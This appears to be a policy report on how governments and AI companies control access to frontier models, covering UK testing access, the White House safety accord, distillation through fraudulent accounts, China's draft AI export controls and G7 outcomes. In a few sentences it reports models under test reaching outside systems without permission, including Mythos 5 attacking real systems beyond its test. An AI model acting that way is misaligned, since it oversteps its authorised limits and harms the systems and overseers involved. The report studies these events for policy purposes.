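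### Why Britain kept its access

No US official has publicly explained the reversal. The Telegraph said Narayan had lobbied for it, and Narayan credited a recent AI summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. But Britain's reported lobbying in June failed, so testing was probably an easier request to grant than the June one.

Only a few people at AISI, a single government body, need access. The British state can vet them and a developer can log everything they do with a model, so the June objection to exempting a whole country hardly applies. The remaining risk is that a stolen AISI login could be worth more to a spy than an ordinary customer's, because AISI staff may have a version without safeguards.

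The companies also gain a lot relative to what they give up. AISI's experts look for weaknesses at public expense, and the developer hears about them before its competitors or customers do. The developer spends some staff time and computing power, and risks an embarrassing report. A company in a hurry may resent the delay, but AISI cannot make it wait for the results.

The United States also benefits. Its own testing centre, CAISI, is short of money and leadership, and Britain's AISI gives it a second group of experienced testers at no cost. A jailbreak that British testers find in an American model would mostly have harmed Americans, who are among its main users. American intelligence agencies have far more resources than CAISI and can run classified tests, but a second team can still help because testers often miss flaws that others find.

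American policy may also have been shifting for domestic reasons. Two days before the Telegraph's report, President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, treats the reversal as part of a softer American stance on international AI safety work. If that is right, British access could be reduced when political attitudes in Washington change again.

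### How easily Washington could interrupt it again

The September request needed no law, licence or published reason. Both companies had promised to work with the British government, but they had learned from the June order how quickly Washington can stop their sales abroad. An American developer that has to choose between the two governments will almost certainly follow its own.

Asking AISI to wait its turn can also have the same effect as refusing it access. Under the voluntary US review framework, US evaluators can have a model for up to 30 days before other partners. If they use all 30 days and the developer releases the model on day 31, AISI gets no time with it before release.

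The EU has a firmer legal position. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. But this power applies to models on the EU market, so it doesn't guarantee access to unreleased ones. A similar British law would have the same gap, and a company under pressure from Washington could respond to the law by launching later in Britain.

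Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Britain could reduce the risk by asking for simultaneous testing. AISI and the US centre tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together in 2024, so they already know how to do it. A written agreement could give both teams access on the same day and let Washington delay the British team only for a stated security reason. US officials would still see every model as early as they do now and would have British results to compare with their own before launch.

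## What AI companies have proposed to and agreed with governments

AI companies take part in this coordination because they hold the model weights, screen users and can switch off access. Officials can order a company to refuse a customer or shut off a model, but the company has to carry out the order. A promise from a few companies can therefore change who uses a model much faster than a new law can, though a company can also drop its promise faster than a legislature can repeal a law.

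### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at an AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The original signatories included the main US developers, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, the UAE's G42 and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. In January 2025, BIS added Zhipu to its Entity List.

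Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to protect unreleased weights from theft.

The companies kept their promise to publish safety policies fairly well. In December 2025 METR, a research group that tests advanced models, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, all of them Seoul signatories. Some were late, including Elon Musk's xAI, which had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished it in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing the model's safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments.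 Google said it had honoured them.

The promise to stop is weaker, because each company writes its own thresholds and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar protection. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training in February 2026, TIME reported, reasoning that a pause by one company would achieve little while others went ahead. OpenAI did halt the rollout of a model over safety concerns in late September 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026). But the company made that decision itself and could legally have continued the rollout.

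### The coalition proposal at the G7 lunch

The heads of the three leading US developers went further on 17 June 2026, at a closed lunch on the last day of the G7 summit in Évian. Anthropic's two newest models had been offline for five days, and diplomats were already discussing access for trusted partners. Most of what is known about the lunch comes from CNBC's unnamed sources and an OpenAI briefing to reporters.

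Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the leaders that countries should cooperate, without China, on "structured access" to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) adds that he wanted joint work on the risks of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined him in calling for the United States to lead a coalition on rules and standards.

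OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and let nations cooperate. Some headlines credited Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with the same plan. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) credits the coalition to Amodei and Hassabis and treats Altman's forum separately, which fits the reported words better. The two proposals need different members, because a group that shares chips and models works only if it excludes some countries, while a testing standard becomes more useful with every country that adopts it. Such a standard could hardly be "globally accepted" without China.

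Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could take a lead role on standards, though he declined to comment publicly. Emmanuel Macron told reporters that regulation had become "imperative". He welcomed Washington's recognition that the strongest models could be dangerous, but called its response to Anthropic's models "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). The lunch produced no binding commitments.

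Nobody publicly defined "structured access", named the coalition's members or said who would write its rules. The largest gap was whether those rules would limit Washington's power to cut off members' access to models. If Canada had joined and the Commerce Department had then sent another letter like the one of 12 June, rules requiring notice and a way to object would have given Canada protection it lacked. Without such rules, Canada would have promised to exclude China and follow American standards, but its banks could still have lost their models without notice.

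The executives could offer their companies' cooperation but could not commit the US government to anything. This makes the plan weaker than PYMNTS's comparison to "a kind of NATO for AI" suggests, since NATO's members have a treaty that commits them to one another.

### The September accord with the White House

The next agreement involved only the US government and American companies. During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that models being tested had reached outside systems without permission. On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX.

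The accord describes four layers of controls but gives no dates. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the description of the controls at length. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with Trump's AI task force on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

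| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways" | Timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
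| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

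Amodei said the accord was only "a start". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies had already taken or promised some of the same steps. The outside auditor and the board committee are the real additions, because they could bring a bad finding to people who don't depend on the product team.

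How much the auditor adds depends on terms that the accord leaves open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify who may do the work, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise by hiring a firm that helped to design its controls and asking it to examine only a few of them, or by giving full access to a firm it had never worked with. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord's wording does leave these terms undefined.

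The task force has few formal ways to make a company comply. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force warned developers in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It could possibly rely on consumer law, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public. That might cover a company that announced an audit and never commissioned one, but a careless audit would be much harder to challenge.

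None of the four layers covers who may use a model, and none addresses allied customers, foreign testers or what should happen when Washington wants to withhold a release. Those questions are left to export law and the administration's unpublished review framework. The layers also don't require a company to publish its audit, so a Dutch bank deciding whether to rely on an American model may learn that an auditor exists but not what the auditor found. Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud services deliver other companies' models to customers around the world, are not signatories.

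### How companies screen customers and detect distillation

Companies restrict access most often through their own terms of service. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. Anthropic already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic began refusing any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. A Singapore start-up owned by a Beijing company is now ineligible, even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore.

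Anthropic's ownership test resembles BIS's headquarters test for chips, though no US law required Anthropic to apply its test to a hosted model. Amodei said in February 2026 that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

Such a ban is hard to enforce. OpenAI asks developers for a government-issued identity document before they can use some advanced models. The document shows who opened the account, but not who is sending the questions or who owns the company behind them. Resellers exploit this by opening many accounts under false or borrowed identities and selling access to customers in China.

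Anthropic described the scale of the problem in February 2026. It said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. The average is modest:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A busy programmer could send that many in a few weeks, so checking each account's volume would miss most of them. Anthropic instead looked for accounts that behaved alike, for example by sharing payment methods or sending similar prompts at coordinated times. These figures come from Anthropic alone, and outsiders can't check them without its account records.

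An operation that Anthropic blocks can move to OpenAI or Google the same day. Anthropic therefore shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were exchanging information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that they and Microsoft founded in 2023. Bloomberg also reported that the exchange was limited, partly because the companies weren't sure how much information they could share under antitrust law.

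### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law generally lets a company choose its own customers, so Anthropic can refuse Chinese-owned companies on its own. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to refuse the same customer, that customer could accuse them of a group boycott under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could see an agreement to delay new models as similar to an agreement among manufacturers to cut production. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their damages.

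Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement.

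The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint against telephone companies because it described little more than parallel behaviour. Four executives who each call for a slowdown may simply share an opinion. US law also protects competitors that lobby the government together, so the Évian proposal probably carried little antitrust risk, but a private understanding about release dates would not have that protection.

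Eleven days after the lawsuit, all four defendants signed the White House accord, which promises regular meetings. Trump's signature doesn't exempt those meetings from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus petrol to raise prices, and the Supreme Court held that tacit approval from federal officials would not have protected them.

The FTC's chairman helps lead the AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The FTC shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, so a federal case over meetings that the administration encourages seems unlikely. However, subscribers don't need the government's permission to sue.

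In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers on whether AI companies needed an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. In a good precedent for such guidance, the Justice Department and the FTC jointly stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In a similar statement, the agencies could tell AI companies that they may exchange the addresses and payment patterns of a distillation network, but not their own prices, customer lists or launch plans.

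Guidance would probably be enough for that kind of sharing, because blocking fraudulent accounts doesn't raise prices for honest customers. It would do much less to reassure companies that wanted to delay a model together, since a regulator's statement doesn't bind private plaintiffs or judges. But a government that wants such a delay can order it by law, and then the companies don't need an agreement with each other. An exemption makes most sense where companies have to act before the government can, and Congress would have to write it narrowly so that it doesn't cover ordinary deals on prices and products.

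### The companies' expertise and their interests

Governments can't write sensible access rules without help from AI companies. Only the provider sees the account records that reveal distillation, and its engineers know which safeguards will remain effective. Anthropic's tests of weaker models during the Fable 5 ban were useful evidence, but Anthropic was also the company that most wanted the ban lifted.

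The companies also often offer the US government complete policy proposals. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in June 2026, while officials were still looking for an approach. Officials short of time and staff will naturally start from such a draft, and they may never consider what OpenAI left out.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports, citing election records, that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. That doesn't show that OpenAI got better terms in September, and Anthropic, which had been fighting the administration for months, signed the same text. But a regulator that relied on fixed rules would have less reason to care which executives were on good terms with the president.

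The signatories don't all want the same rules. When China can't buy advanced chips, Nvidia loses sales, but Anthropic benefits because its Chinese competitors have less computing power. All six are big enough to pay for audits, but Desai warns that assessments too expensive for small companies would leave gaps in the market. One remedy is to base the duties on what a model can do, so that a small company would need an expensive audit only if its model were dangerous.

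A proposal that costs its author money deserves somewhat more trust. Anthropic's ownership rule cost it revenue, which suggests that the security concern is sincere, although the rule also keeps its product away from competitors. The coalition plan cost the developers very little. It would have secured their access to allied markets, excluded their Chinese rivals and made their own models the benefit of membership. Allies might still want such a coalition, but would have good reason to bring their own testers to the negotiations and insist that models from Mistral or Cohere qualify on equal terms.

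## China's export controls and its rival offer of access

The coalition that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed in Évian would exclude China, the only other country whose developers build models near the frontier. Chinese companies give many of these models away, but Beijing is now deciding which ones they may export. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies.

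### What the draft lists

China's export-control catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted ones, which they need a licence to export. The October draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the commerce ministry called this a routine update that targets no particular country.

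The main AI entries look like this:

| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" | Models trained on "important data", or above any one of three thresholds |
| AI agents | High-performing agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above set performance levels |
| Hacking | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities |
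| Hardware | None | AI chip design and fast links between chips in large clusters |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories in China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data has the closest connection to national security and the economy. The controls would cover a model trained on such data, whatever its size.

The Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (2026) lists the three thresholds for large models: 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. The Biden administration chose the same number of training operations for its AI Diffusion Rule.

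The parameter threshold covers some models that the first one would miss. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts towards the number of training operations. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10^24 operations

That is less than a tenth of the computing threshold, but the developer would still need a licence because of the model's size. According to Nanfengchuang, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters.

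The top-ten test is harder to apply, because rankings depend on the benchmark and a model can drop out of the top ten within weeks. The limits for agents are more precise. For example, an agent system could need a licence if it coordinates at least 60 agents at once or works with at least 200 outside tools, provided it also meets set accuracy levels. Leading commercial agents probably meet some of these tests already.

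### Registration now, licences later

The list was still a draft when China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described it on 2 November. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final version was known by early December. Exporters may get little warning of the final version, since the catalogue's previous revision took effect on the day it was published, according to IP March's *China Revised Catalogue Of Technologies Prohibited Or Restricted From Export Again* (2025). That revision took a little over six months to go from draft to final text. At a similar pace, the new list would be final in late April 2027.

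Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), requires this in four situations:

- A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses someone abroad to use technology held in China.
- A foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of the technology.
- The ministry tells the company to register for some other reason.

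The exporter has to identify the recipient, the destination country, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal. The rule also covers exports that had started but not finished by 16 October. The fourth situation resembles an American "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports, except that here the company only has to register.

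Registration seems to be quick. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, reported that by 22 October the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, released technology as open source and licensed it for use abroad. The account was arguing that China isn't closing itself off, so it had reason to choose two cases that went smoothly.

Once the list is final, exporters of restricted technology will need permission, which normally takes two applications under China's technology-export regulations. Officials have 30 working days to decide whether a company may negotiate with the foreign buyer, and another 15 to approve the signed contract. The draft replaces this with automatic licences in several situations, such as when a Chinese company builds and runs its own data centre abroad, or sends a chip design to a foreign factory for production. Leonhard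 Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics pointed out that most of the controls are not export bans, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026).

The third situation, a change of control, follows from Beijing's experience with Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, the state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Officials had to use a foreign-investment review to stop that deal after Meta had announced it, but with registration they would learn of a similar deal earlier.

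Another rule restricts the Singapore route. According to Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, investment regulations that took effect on 1 July extend the catalogue to technology that a Chinese company transfers as part of an investment abroad. A founder who moves restricted technology into a new foreign subsidiary may therefore need a licence, even without an outside buyer.

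### Why hosted use needs no licence

The commerce ministry bases its decision on whether restricted technology moves out of China. The state broadcaster 央视新闻 carried the ministry's explanation to reporters in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

Suppose a Malaysian bank wants to use a closed Chinese model that is on the restricted list. The developer needs no licence if the bank queries the model on servers in China through an API, because the weights stay there. It needs a licence to give the bank a copy to run on its own machines, since the weights would then leave China. The developer could also host the model on a cloud it owns in Malaysia. The ministry considers this less risky and would allow an automatic licence, presumably because a Chinese company would still control the weights.

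Websites, apps and software subscriptions are exempt for the same reason as programming interfaces. The ministry also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device. This exemption doesn't quite fit the ministry's reasoning, because a copy of the model does leave China, although a phone can hold only a small model.

The exemption protects a growing business. Chinese models have gained customers abroad since early 2025 because they are cheap and improving, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The exemption also leaves Chinese models as open to distillation by foreign competitors as American models are.

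Hosted access may not stay exempt for the strongest models. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Those talks preceded the draft, so officials may have decided against the limits or may prefer to impose them privately.

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and gives companies automatic licences for future open-source releases. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the size threshold, but Nanfengchuang places it in the world's top ten. The new rules wouldn't restrict it, because anyone can already download the weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption for public technology doesn't cover it.

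An automatic licence still requires a filing, so officials know about a release before it happens. If they later decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, they could withdraw the automatic treatment. The licence also wouldn't cover prohibited technology, such as a model trained on core data.

### How the Chinese and American rules differ

| | China's draft | United States |
|---|---|---|
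| Weights of closed models | Licence above any of three thresholds | The Diffusion Rule required a licence at 10^26 operations; BIS never enforced this and repealed it in November 2026 |
| Open weights | Exempt if already public; automatic licence for new releases | Exempt under the Diffusion Rule |
| Hosted access | No licence | No general licence requirement; BIS required one for two Anthropic models for 18 days |
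| Destinations | Same list for every country, with some easier licensing | Three tiers under the Diffusion Rule; all foreigners under the June order |
| Training data | Can lead to a ban or a licence requirement | Not a criterion |

Under China's draft rules, the German hospital that lost Fable 5 in June would have kept access to a hosted Chinese model. The draft is also more predictable in one respect, because it gives developers numbers they can check in advance, while the United States keeps the thresholds for its voluntary review secret. But the Chinese government can pressure a company without using the catalogue, and a foreign customer would have little chance of challenging that pressure.

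Yuyuan Tantian argues that Washington sorts buyers by country and political bloc, while Beijing regulates the act of exporting. This fairly describes the draft's thresholds, but China uses other laws against particular buyers. In mid-2026 it put 20 Japanese organisations on its export-control list and another 20 on a watch list, according to the 6 July issue of 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government. China's ministry also promises easier technology exports among members of an international organisation that China proposed.

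### China's offer to other countries

China's most useful offer is a model that nobody else can switch off. A ministry in Africa or Southeast Asia can download Kimi K3, run it on local machines and keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. Trusted-partner access to an American model doesn't guarantee continued use.

The ministry would still need suitable hardware, usually from Nvidia, and it would have to make the model safe itself. In autumn 2025 the US testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier to jailbreak than the American models it compared them with, and that they repeated Chinese government positions on disputed subjects. The centre represents a competitor, but anyone with the weights can rerun the jailbreak tests. A user can retrain an open-weight model to change its behaviour, though this takes skilled staff.

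Beijing combines these free models with a diplomatic programme. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan. The 13-point Chinese plan calls for shared infrastructure, open-source communities, common technical standards, cooperation on safety testing, and training for developing countries. It assigns the main role in global governance to the United Nations, where China can count on more support than in a group of wealthy democracies. Governments that endorse the plan take on no legal duties.

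Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated purposes are to help countries develop AI together, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and align their rules and standards. President Xi Jinping promoted it again that November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. As proposed in 2025, the organisation would be open to any interested country and would have no power to inspect data centres, license models or punish members.

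The commerce ministry's October statement also promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports that members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. The value of this promise is hard to judge because the ministry named neither the members nor the technologies. If it mainly means faster approval of open-source releases, members gain little, since everyone can already download those. Copies of restricted closed models would be worth much more, and providing them would mean China was running its own trusted-partner scheme.

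### Rare earths against chip controls

Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as the strong magnets in electric motors, drones and chip-making machines. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Ford had to close its Chicago factory for a week in May because it ran short of magnets.

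The United States then imposed its own export controls, telling the main suppliers of chip-design software in late May that they needed licences to sell to China. When the two governments met in London in June, China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. The United States lifted the software restriction in early July, in effect trading a control on chip technology for supplies of magnets.

The next exchange was larger. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* describes how BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies on 29 September 2025 to businesses at least 50% owned by those companies. Ten days later, China issued seven announcements on export controls, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *China's Major Escalation Of Export Control Measures*. One rule, much like American controls on foreign-made goods, could require a company outside China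 to get a Chinese licence for a product if listed Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the product's value. China also planned to review rare-earth exports case by case if they were for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed a truce. The United States suspended the ownership rule for a year, and China did the same with its October controls. Older measures remained on both sides, including China's April licensing system and most US controls on chips and chip-making machines. China's leverage over rare earths had therefore stopped Washington from expanding its controls, but had not made it lift the main ones.

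The threat works because factories run out of magnets in weeks, while a chip ban takes years to do its full damage. This gives China an advantage in a short dispute. The advantage will shrink if other countries build their own refineries, which is an aim of Pax Silica.

The truce affected US policy again in June 2026, when the Commerce Department put off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to the 22 June issue of 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). Washington also cut off hospitals and banks in allied countries that month.

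Retaliation continued despite the truce. On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of alleged Chinese military companies. Two weeks later, China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten US companies, according to *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese institute that studies trade controls. Some of the ten are rare-earth businesses, so the ban may slow the search for alternatives to Chinese supply.

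In August, China took five more measures after the United States restricted Chinese communications equipment and companies that Washington accuses of using forced labour. The measures included tighter controls on drone-related exports to the United States, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the US actions violated the two leaders' agreement.

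### What the two governments have agreed about AI

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. At the second meeting, they agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each side and to start a dialogue on AI. AsiaOne reports that the two governments also set up a channel to communicate about incidents involving advanced AI.

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute had already seen Mythos 5 attack real systems outside its test in July. If an American model did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a military attack. Washington could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers stop it. However, American officials would have to admit an embarrassing failure, and Beijing might not believe them.

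Presidents Biden and Xi had earlier agreed, in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is narrow and requires little of either side, since neither wants software to start a nuclear war. None of these agreements, as reported, limits the models that a company may build, publish or sell.

The October draft appeared about three weeks after the Washington meeting. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, said the draft showed how fragile the truce was and warned that the United States might retaliate. But according to Yuyuan Tantian, Chinese officials had been preparing it since the first half of the year. If so, the timing is weak evidence that Beijing meant the draft as a response to the meeting.

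### Whether to include China

China's progress is the main reason to include it in agreements on dangerous capabilities. If the United States and its allies agree to hold back models that can break into power grids, the grids are protected only until a Chinese developer publishes a comparable model. Open-weight models are about six months behind the leading models at hacking. Six months is enough time to repair many known flaws but not to replace old equipment in thousands of utilities.

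Beijing also appears to share some of Washington's fears. The October draft would prohibit exports of AI that writes malicious code, and the ministry warned that "non-state actors" could use such AI against critical infrastructure. If Beijing already wants to stop this technology from spreading, it gives up little by promising other governments that it will. Chinese and American negotiators could start with such promises, since neither side would have to trust the other's wider intentions.

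A coalition without China could do more and act sooner. Its members could share chips, closed weights and detailed results on how to bypass safeguards, none of which Washington would give to a rival. They would also avoid giving China a veto like Russia's in the Wassenaar Arrangement. China would probably ask for looser chip controls in return for its cooperation. AsiaOne credits those controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, so the United States would give up some of that lead for a promise it might be unable to verify.

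Excluding China gives it less reason to restrain its developers. Each open-weight model they release makes it harder for the coalition to withhold a capability and attracts countries the coalition left out. If the United States offers conditional access and China offers free downloads, many governments will accept both and feel little loyalty to either.

The two approaches can coexist if their tasks stay separate. Allies can keep sharing chips and closed models with each other while the United States and China exchange incident reports and agree not to release certain hacking tools. It is difficult to keep the US-China arrangement separate from trade, because after the disputes over magnets and chip-design software, either government could be tempted to suspend AI talks to win a concession on tariffs.

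### How anyone could check compliance

Open-weight models are the easiest to check because anyone can download and test them. British and American testers could assess Kimi K3 without asking the Chinese government. Yuyuan Tantian reasonably argues that many more institutions can judge the risks because testing costs far less than training. But outsiders can't test a model that a developer keeps for its own staff or shares only with an intelligence agency.

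A limit on training would be harder to verify. Suppose the two countries agreed to report every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that both have used. If developers get 40% of an H100's rated speed in practice, the work takes:

10^26 ÷ (989 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 253 billion chip-seconds, or 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could therefore reach the threshold with 30,000 H100s in about 98 days. Inspectors could probably find a data centre of that size from its electricity use and cooling equipment, but they couldn't tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also split the training between several sites or rent chips in a third country. The number of operations is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing.

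On-site inspectors could learn more from the operator's records, but those records also contain commercial and military secrets, so neither government is likely to give the other's officials access soon. A more modest option is for each side to run an agreed set of tests and exchange the scores, though a developer could submit a model weaker than its best.

The same problem exists inside a coalition, since even Britain's testers can lose early access to American models. Members would also need to know how advanced China's models were, because that determines how long withholding a model is useful. Without access to unreleased Chinese models, they would have to estimate China's progress from published ones and from intelligence.

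## What the G7, the G20 and the AI summits can agree

Leaders at a summit can adopt a text, but they can't inspect a data centre or grant an export licence. Most of the work on the text happens before they arrive. Each leader's personal representative, called a sherpa, negotiates drafts with the other sherpas for months, and ministers settle many technical passages at their own meetings. The leaders then adopt the text if nobody objects.

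If a member objects, the host can publish a chair's summary or statement, which doesn't need every member's approval. *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026) reports that Canada wrote one in 2025, after President Trump left the G7 summit in Kananaskis early.

The G7, the G20 and the AI summits can use an adopted text to state a position, give officials a task, or ask companies and governments to report on what they do. Reporting is the most useful of these to outsiders, because they can compare what a company reports with what it later does.

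### What the leaders adopted in Évian

The G7 leaders unanimously adopted nine statements in June 2026. *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026) lists their subjects as geopolitics, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical minerals, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and children's safety online. None of the statements was devoted to AI access or export controls, although the order against Anthropic had been issued five days earlier and the leaders had just had lunch with the heads of the AI companies.

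The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) covers frontier AI in three sentences, about 100 of its 1,299 words. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks arising from artificial intelligence". They asked the G7 cyber expert group, which works on cyber security in the financial sector, to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices", but only "as appropriate". They also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another, and set no deadline for any of this work.

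The tasks could still help, because a central bank that learns early what Mythos 5 can do to payment software has more time to press its suppliers for fixes. But officials can exchange such warnings without any other government getting the model.

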